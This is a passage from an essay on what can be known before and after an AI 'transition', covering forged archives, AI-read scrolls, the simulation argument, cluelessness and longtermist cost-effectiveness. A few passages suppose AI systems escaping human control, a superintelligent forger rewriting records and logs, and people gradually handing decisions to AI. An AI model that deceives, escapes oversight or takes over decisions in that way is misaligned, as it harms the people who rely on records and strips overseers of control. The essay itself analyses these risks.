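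Cleland similarly thinks fakes are hard to get away with because other traces usually reveal them. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed a forged document in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope power over the western empire. He did so partly by showing that its Latin contained words from centuries after Constantine. But Valla knew more about old Latin than the forger did. A superintelligent forger wouldn't make that mistake, and if a single authority held the whole archive in digital form, the forger could alter every copy and every log at the same time. Soviet censors failed to alter every copy when they removed the police chief Nikolai Yezhov from a photograph with Stalin, so people can still see him in the prints they missed.

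Beings who could easily invent a consistent archive would have to ask whether somebody before them had done so, and an archive's consistency would no longer be strong evidence that it was accurate. They would have most reason to doubt the records of how the people or machines in charge came to power, since whoever won would have had the means and a motive to change those records.

### Reading what looked lost

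AI has also recovered evidence that historians had nearly given up on. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum to charcoal, and many fall apart when unrolled. Researchers now scan them with X-rays and use software to trace and flatten the layers. The ink is hard to see in the scans because it is mostly carbon, like the burnt papyrus, but neural networks can detect the slight differences in texture it creates. By the end of 2023, Youssef Nader, Luke Farritor and Julian Schilliger had revealed more than 2,000 Greek letters from one closed scroll, about 5% of its text, in which the author discusses pleasure. In 2025 other researchers read the title of a second closed scroll, *On Vices*, by the philosopher Philodemus.

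In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published Aeneas, a system trained on about 177,000 Latin inscriptions that helps historians with damaged ones. On average it dates an inscription to within 13 years of the range historians give, and it picks the right one of 62 Roman provinces 72% of the time. For gaps of up to ten letters, the correct text is among its first twenty suggestions 73% of the time.

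The networks used to read the scrolls detected ink in small patches of papyrus without using any knowledge of Greek, so the words they revealed are good evidence of real ink. Aeneas, by contrast, fills gaps with the wording usual in similar inscriptions. It will often be right about a standard phrase, but it is least reliable where the missing words were unusual, and those may be the ones historians care about most.

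More intelligence would improve both methods, but neither could go beyond the evidence. Sober and Steel cite the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that an analysis using only a trace of an event can't provide more information about the event than the trace does. A better mind can get closer to that limit or find more traces. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, of which seven survive complete. A superintelligence might write a hundred more that no scholar could tell from his, but it couldn't know which lines, if any, he had written.

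Encryption shows exactly how information that is hard to recover differs from information that is lost. Ordinary encryption scrambles a long message with a short secret key, and usually only one key turns the result back into sensible language, so a better mathematician or computer may still recover the message. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which people use once and destroy. Depending on the key, a scrambled three-letter word could decode to any of the 17,576 possible combinations of three letters. Once the pad is gone, nobody can tell from the scrambled text whether the word was "yes" or "war".

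Physics may preserve more of the past than this suggests. If its basic laws never turn two different pasts into the same present, every past event still makes some difference to the present. But much of that difference leaves the Earth as light and heat, and nobody can catch up with light that has already left.

### Which side of the transition are we on?

People who could fabricate an archive might also simulate people living in a fabricated past. In 2003 Bostrom argued that advanced civilisations could run "ancestor simulations", detailed computer models of earlier history whose inhabitants are conscious and don't know they are simulated. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

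Let *p* be the share of civilisations like ours that eventually run such simulations, and *N* the average number of histories that each of them simulates. There are then *pN* simulated histories for every real one, so the simulated share of all histories is

$$f = \frac{pN}{pN + 1}$$

Suppose 1% of civilisations reach this stage and simulate an average of 1,000 histories each. For every 100 real histories there would then be 1,000 simulated ones, so 10 of every 11 histories would be simulated. If only one civilisation in a million did so, about one history in 1,000 would be simulated.

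Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations die out or stop before they can run many ancestor simulations, almost none of those that can run them choose to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He didn't claim to know which, and suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly between them. If we are in a simulation, we live after somebody's transition while believing that we live before our own, and our fossils may not have come from real dinosaurs.

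The argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If that is false, the people in simulated histories have no experiences and can't be mistaken about where they live. The argument also assumes that if 10 in 11 people with experiences like ours are simulated, each of us should be 10/11 sure of being simulated. The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejected that step. On some theories of knowledge, a person looking at a real tree has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even if their experiences feel exactly alike. That may preserve the real person's knowledge, but it doesn't give anyone a way to test whether they are simulated.

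Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. Bostrom estimates computing power from the physics we observe, but if we are in a simulation, the world outside may have different physics. He can reply that the argument needs these estimates only on the assumption that we are *not* simulated. Anyone who starts from that assumption and accepts large values of *p* and *N* then has to conclude that they probably are simulated. The objection does mean that simulated people would know very little about their simulators.

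The formula also counts histories, while the argument is about people. Suppose each of the 99 civilisations that run no simulations has 100 times as many people as the one that does. Then only about 9% of all people are simulated, not 91%. Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki acknowledged this gap in 2011 and proposed repairs that require extra assumptions about the sizes of civilisations.

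The argument's greatest weakness is that *p* and *N* are guesses about what people or machines afterwards will want to do, which is among the hardest things to forecast. Their successors might forbid ancestor simulations because an accurate one would have to include every famine and war. Simulations would also be less useful to historians than they sound, because the programmers would have to make something up where no trace survived, and rerunning the simulation wouldn't show whether they had guessed right. The argument is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but not to accept any particular value of *f*.

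### What will probably stay knowable

If our history is real, its large physical facts will probably remain discoverable. Nuclear tests spread plutonium through lake beds and ice all over the world, and half of it will still be there in 24,000 years. Cities, mines and changes in the air have left equally widespread traces. Even if every computer file is lost, later people should be able to work out roughly how many of us there were, what we ate and when we began to burn oil. They will probably also have the texts of laws and popular books, which many separate libraries hold. They should also know the course of major public events that millions of people recorded independently.

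Their knowledge of ordinary lives will be patchier. Some people will leave behind many photographs and messages and others almost nothing, depending on their language, the services they used and whether a company kept its servers running. Historians will find it harder to tell a person's own words from a machine's in records from the 2020s onwards. Thoughts that nobody expressed and conversations that nobody recorded or remembered probably can't be recovered.

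The transition may fall between these extremes. Later people would almost certainly know that it happened, and probably roughly when. But a few people in private meetings, or machines exchanging files that nobody kept, might make the decisions that determined how it went. Small causes often leave few traces, even when their effects are huge. Historians know the Cuban missile crisis in great detail from the archives of several governments, yet until 2002 hardly anyone had heard the story that Vasily Arkhipov helped stop a Soviet submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. That story rests mainly on the memory of one officer who was aboard, and other veterans have disputed it.

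## Should present-day priorities dominate when so little is known about what follows?

If people living before the transition can't foresee how their choices will affect the world after it, it seems sensible for them to ignore that world and do whatever brings the most good sooner. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a general version of this argument in 1903. In a passage Tarsney quotes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Moore says that no rational person would rely on forecasts more than a few centuries ahead. He adds that people generally think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good within "a few years or months or days". *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes forecasts beyond about five years as almost useless for policy.

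If Lifland and colleagues are right about how soon AI could automate white-collar work, even someone who cares only about the next five years has to think about the transition. The argument for a five-year limit would then exclude only what comes after the transition.

Bostrom argued in 1998 that if the world after the transition were totally unpredictable, we would have no reason to steer the transition. The same argument applies to hurrying it. A company couldn't justify building superintelligence by saying it will cure diseases, because that is also a forecast about the world afterwards.

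Hardly anyone believes in total unpredictability, and even Vinge didn't hold to it consistently. People who want society to concentrate on the present usually hold the weaker view that our forecasts are too poor to act on. Philosophers call this worry cluelessness, which means having no good reason to think an act's long-run effects are better or worse than those of the alternatives.

### Ignorance that cancels out and ignorance that doesn't

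James Lenman argued in 2000 that cluelessness makes consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, useless as a guide. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, illustrates the problem with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even this delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the good deed.

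Moore hoped that such effects would fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks they are more likely to grow, since each changed child goes on to change others. The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out either. Suppose the deed has 10,000 later effects, each as important as helping the old lady and each equally likely to be good or bad. Their total would typically be about 100 times as large as the original benefit, in either direction, because 100 is the square root of 10,000. In hindsight, the deed would be the better choice only about half the time.

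Someone deciding whether to help an old lady cross the road has no more reason to expect that helping will lead to a future tyrant than that walking on will. These possibilities are equally probable, so they cancel out in the expected value, and her safe crossing is reason enough to help. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, adds a statistical reason for optimism. People can learn that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though they can't trace the results of any single act.

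Lenman objected that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely leads to contradictions. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and the chance that it is red is a half if "red" and "not red" are equally likely, but a tenth if each of ten colours is. This is a problem for the general principle, but it matters less here, because every story in which helping leads to a tyrant has a matching story in which walking on leads to one.

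Other choices lack this symmetry. Suppose a government considers a law to slow domestic AI research. The law might give researchers time to make the systems safe, or it might let a less careful country take the lead. There are specific reasons to expect each outcome, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks it is a real problem, unlike the simple cluelessness in the street example. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

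A small calculation shows how much depends on knowing the direction of an effect. One act does 1 unit of good now. Another affects something worth 10,000 units afterwards, but there is only a 1% chance that its effect survives the transition. If *s* is the chance of survival, *N* the size of the effect and *q* the chance that it helps rather than harms, the second act is worth

$$s\,N\,(2q-1)$$

At *q* = 55%, the act aimed at the future is worth 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.10 = 10 units, ten times as much as the act that helps now. At 50% it is worth nothing. The two acts are equally good at 50.5%, so an advantage of just over half a percentage point over a coin toss is enough to justify the act aimed at the future.

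Few people could honestly say that their chance of helping is 50.5% rather than 49.5%. If an act would gain or lose 100 units, and someone can say only that its chance of helping is between 45% and 55%, its expected value could be anywhere from −10 to +10. An act that is sure to gain one unit now also affects the world afterwards. Money for a hospital makes a country richer and its population larger, which could change who builds AI and how carefully. Complex cluelessness therefore applies to near-term charity too, and it favours the present only if people agree to leave out every effect whose direction they can't judge.

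Finding out more can be a better response. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 45% or 55%, and research would reveal which. Half the time people would learn that the act is worth 10 units and do it, and otherwise they would take the sure unit. They would gain 5.5 units on average, 4.5 more than the sure unit they could have had without the research. The research is therefore worth over four times as much as the act that helps now. This works only if research can settle the question before anyone has to choose, and for some questions about the transition it probably can't.

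### Effects that fade

The 1% chance of survival was an invented number. Tarsney builds a model to show how much depends on it. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit. Efforts to prevent human extinction would slightly raise the chance that a civilisation exists in a thousand years, and their value after that date is, in simplified notation,

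$$p\int_0^{T}\bigl(v_e+v_s\,n(t)\bigr)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

Here *p* is the change in the chance of survival, *v<sub>e</sub>* is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, *v<sub>s</sub>* is the yearly value of each settled star, *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by time *t*, and *T* is when life becomes impossible. The important number is *r*, the yearly rate of events that undo the difference, such as a later catastrophe that kills everybody anyway or another intelligent species evolving to take our place. The chance that no such event has happened by time *t* is *e<sup>−rt</sup>*.

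Tarsney deliberately chooses numbers that disfavor the long-term option. He supposes that a thousand years of work on survival by all of humanity would raise the chance of surviving by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If people never leave the solar system, the integral comes to roughly *pv<sub>e</sub>*/*r*. Preventing extinction then beats public health only if fewer than about 1.2 undoing events happen every hundred million years, an extremely demanding condition. If people settle the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, the value at stake grows with the cube of time, and preventing extinction wins even if an undoing event happens every 7,400 years.

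These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement in survival, and the solar system eventually holds a hundred times as much value as the Earth does today, one event every 170 years or so is rare enough for the long-term option to win, even without settling the stars. Allowing for uncertainty also favours that option. Tarsney assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to settling space and, if that happens, another one-in-a-thousand chance to a very stable civilisation. Those assumptions alone make preventing extinction about 47 times as good as public health. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, multiplied by an already minuscule *p*. Tarsney is uneasy about this, and thinks the case for the far future may require a "fanatical" willingness to bet on tiny probabilities.

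The model fits the transition imperfectly. It assumes that all work over the next thousand years is equally valuable, whereas a few years of work just before an intelligence explosion might matter much more. Tarsney also expects the effects of reforming values and institutions to fade faster than those of preventing extinction, because later people can undo the reforms or would have made them anyway, but that is less true if the transition leads to lock-in.

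David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts the size of the benefits. The contents list of *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with him, includes three of his objections: advocates confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, they ignore background risk, and they assume that a "time of perils" is about to end.

A high risk of extinction doesn't by itself make preventing it astronomically valuable, because the people saved will soon face the same danger again. If the background risk is a 20% chance of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). Removing this century's risk entirely and leaving the rest alone would raise that to five. The gain would also be one century if the risk were 1% or 50%.

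The gain is much larger if the risk drops after this century. With a 20% risk this century and 0.1% in each later one, humanity can expect to last 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds 200. Many who expect such a drop think superintelligence will cause it. But that is a forecast about the world after superintelligence, and other such forecasts have better support. Tarsney calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall, plausible but highly speculative.

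Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, but the estimate assumes the reduction applies to the risk over a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century, which no single act today could guarantee.

### What can wait for superintelligence

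Many people who take the transition seriously would still leave most long-term problems alone. They argue that if AI systems escape human control, nothing else people prepare will matter, and if the systems do what people want, they can solve the other problems better than we can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some problems. Having more people search for new drugs by hand could help patients who are ill before AI can search much faster, but would make little difference after that. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough that preparing for it can wait too, though MacAskill and Moorhouse want a few people to learn about it now.

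MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why other problems can't wait. A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. For example, someone might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the superintelligence that others had hoped would restore the balance of power. Training officials and negotiating treaties take years. Precedents also last, as the most recent major agreement on outer space has, staying in force nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements by around 2027.

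Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. For example, the United States and China could each promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will give the other a fifth of the world's resources. Each may prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything. If the value of resources rises with the square root of their quantity, the guaranteed fifth is worth about 45% as much as having everything, and the gamble is worth 20%. Once one side has won, it has no reason to offer the deal and may have no reason to keep one it has already made. Such a bargain is therefore worth little unless the two countries can build it into systems that the winner can't easily change.

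Early work can also affect the help that AI gives later. People can decide now whether AI advisers should flatter politicians or challenge them, and who should have access to these advisers. A civil servant with the right security clearance and a few months of practice might be able to use a superintelligent adviser when it matters.

To apply this test, people need to forecast which problem will come first and which opportunities will close, but not what anyone will want in 2100. Still, the order of events is uncertain, and a rule written too early may fit the technology badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could sometimes postpone the problem instead, such as by agreeing not to send probes beyond the solar system until they have better advice.

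The decision whether to hand power to superintelligence is harder to postpone in this way, because leaving it to a superintelligence already hands over an important decision. AI leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give superintelligent AI the power to decide. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

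Anthropic answered that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

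Amodei's distinction is clear in extreme cases, but many cases fall between them. For example, ministers might be free to reject an AI's draft budget but never do so, because its last fifty budgets were better than theirs. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a scenario from the researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues in which people voluntarily hand over influence, one useful step at a time, until they have little control left. So the formal power to decide matters less than people's ability to reclaim a decision from the AI and manage without it. People can test that ability before superintelligence arrives, for example by having a ministry work without its AI systems for a week each year.

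### Surviving, and surviving well

Even people who agree on preparing for the world after an intelligence explosion disagree about what to aim for. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok for acting in the general good: maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Following the rule takes comparatively little foresight because it doesn't require choosing between good futures.

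William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise maxipok in Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). In their main example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger but make the future 5% worse at all later times, by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, even though the future is worth 0.95 of its full value on average with it and 0.99 without it.

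MacAskill and Assadi argue that putting the avoidance of catastrophe first would be a safe rule only if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since avoiding catastrophe would then largely determine how good the future is. They doubt that futures divide so sharply, partly because different groups may split the resources of space. If a third of those groups use their share well, the future could be about a third as good as the best possible one.

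This is a good objection to an exclusive focus on catastrophe, but the example assumes people know the loss is 5%. If it were really half a percent, the world government would be the better choice, and nobody can estimate the loss that precisely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against Maxipok* also pointed out that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. A rule can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, particularly when the alternative requires estimates that nobody can make.

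Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argues for looking beyond survival because there is more room to improve how well the future goes. Most people already expect humanity to survive the century, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe at about one in six. Forethought thinks humanity is much further from the best future it could have than from securing its survival.

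There may be more room for improvement, yet little anyone can do about it. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two city councils, each with an even chance of passing a bill. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who has already made a decision that nobody outside knows. A campaigner can achieve much more in the first council.

To put a number on this, Forethought assumes that a given effort always shifts the odds of success by the same factor. The effect on the probability is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true chance of success. When *p* is uncertain, with mean *p̄*, the average effect is proportional to

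$$\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p}) - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Suppose someone gives humanity a 10% chance of flourishing. If they are certain that the true chance is 10%, the formula gives 0.09. If they instead think there is a 90% probability that the true chance is 1% and a 10% probability that it is 91%, the mean is still 10%, but the formula gives about 0.017, so the same effort achieves less than a fifth as much.

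On Forethought's own estimates, this makes work on flourishing about 60% less effective than it first appeared, so work on survival looks about twice as good by comparison. The essay's author is cautious about drawing big conclusions, and notes that a factor of two is small when everything else is so uncertain. One of the essay's rules of thumb is to prefer problems whose difficulty is known, other things equal, which gives some support to present-day work. People know a good deal about how hard it is to get vitamin supplements to children, but very little about how hard it is to make a civilisation flourish.

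### Is this an unusual time?

All this preparation makes more sense if people now have unusual influence over what follows. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill questioned this in a 2019 essay. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, a century picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential. Later people will also know more, so it might be better to save resources for them than to use those resources now.

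Ord replied that we shouldn't expect influence to be spread evenly over all those centuries, since people who live early, while everyone is on one planet, can affect everybody who comes later. Growth gives another reason to think our time is unusual. Karnofsky points out that an economy growing at 2% a year would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years, and the galaxy has only roughly 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth like today's therefore can't last for more than a small part of a long history.

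The writer Freddie deBoer made a similar objection to Scott Alexander in 2024. He argued that modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important events fell within our own lifetimes. By that count, an 80-year life has about a 1-in-3,750 chance of including any one event placed at random. Alexander replied that counting people makes more sense than counting years. About 7% of everyone ever born is alive today, so if important events happen in proportion to the number of people alive to cause them, the chance is about one in fourteen.

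Both calculations give only a starting point, which evidence can change. DeBoer is right that the evidence has to be good, because people in many periods have believed they lived at the decisive moment. Measurements of AI progress show that AI research is speeding up, which is better evidence than a feeling of importance, but they don't show that anyone can steer the result. Nobody needs to show that this is the *most* influential time, because in the earlier calculation a 1% chance that an effect survives was enough. MacAskill himself now thinks lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

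### People who need help now

The case for helping people now doesn't depend on the future being unpredictable. Vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, according to figures Tarsney takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The people who benefit already exist, and many moral views hold that their claims differ in kind from those of people who may never be born. On such views, a government that neglects its sick citizens wrongs them even if spending the money elsewhere slightly improves the odds for a distant civilisation.

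Their needs also meet MacAskill and Moorhouse's test for problems that can't wait. A child who dies of measles in 2027 can't benefit from discoveries superintelligence makes in 2035, and loses even more than we would ordinarily think if the transition goes well. If it goes badly, the years before it may be the last good ones for anyone.

However, people who care only about those alive today still have reason to pay attention to the transition. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. If that happened soon, it would kill eight billion people, so the expected loss is about 30 million lives. If a billion dollars of safety work reduced this risk by a hundredth of its size, it would save about 300,000 lives on average, at roughly $3,300 each, which is close to the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements. With the experts'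 median of 3%, the same work would be about eight times as cost-effective. Nobody knows whether a billion dollars would buy that reduction, and many people alive now will have died of other causes by late this century. But the comparison requires no forecast about the world after the transition except whether people survive.

Some policies are useful whichever of these views is right:

- Laboratories that watch sewage for new viruses would catch ordinary influenza as well as an engineered plague.
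- Good unemployment insurance helps people in a normal recession, and would matter far more if machines replaced whole professions.
- Incident reports from AI companies help customers now and may give early warning of something worse.
- Governments that let their staff use strong AI models safely could offer better services, and would be less at a loss in an emergency.

MacAskill and Moorhouse particularly favour improving decision-making because it also helps with problems that nobody has thought of. These policies still cost money that could buy vitamins, and some could do harm, since a tool that makes a good government more competent would do the same for a bad one. The policies are a sensible place to start because people who disagree about the transition can agree on them, though any one of those people might know of something better.

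### Careers, health and children

Individuals face a smaller version of the same problem, and several writers have published advice for them. In Open Thread 415 of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tells well-off readers that they don't need to join an AI company to avoid being left behind. Employees' main advantage is their shares in the company, and outsiders can buy some of these shares or invest in firms that own them. He takes the risk of rule by a few executives seriously, but he says starting an ordinary software company won't make anyone one of those rulers. He thinks people who fear that outcome should work to prevent it.

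Benjamin Todd's *How not to lose your job to AI*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2025, recommends skills that AI finds difficult, skills that people need in order to use AI, and work that society would want much more of if it became cheaper. It also advises caution about very long training, since AI could take over a profession before the student finishes. If the chance of that is 5% each year, the profession has a 66% chance of surviving eight years of training. At 15% a year, the chance is 27%. This calculation leaves out whatever the student enjoys or learns during the training, and it matters less for someone whose training would be useful in the transition. For example, a young official who spends those years learning how AI works may be one of the few people in a meeting who can question its advice.

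For health, the best-known advice comes from *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, a 2004 book by Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman. It urges readers to stay healthy by existing methods until better medicine arrives. Someone who lives a few years longer might still be alive when a cure arrives, and so gain decades. That reasoning supports giving up smoking and treating high blood pressure, which are worthwhile even if the cure never comes. It gives much less support to the more than two hundred supplement pills a day that Kurzweil was taking, because most of them lacked good evidence. It is also a poor reason to neglect one's health now in the hope that a machine will repair the damage.

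In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz advised readers to keep plans that would work in an ordinary future, and to avoid choices, such as running up large debts, that would ruin them if the world stayed normal. He told people who wanted children to have them. He argued that children make life better even if it turns out to be short, and said he would rather exist for a while than not at all. Not everyone accepts that a person benefits from being born. But waiting is risky either way, because a woman of 36 who puts off having a child until the future is clearer may find at 44 that she can't have one, unless medicine has advanced as quickly as the forecasters hope.
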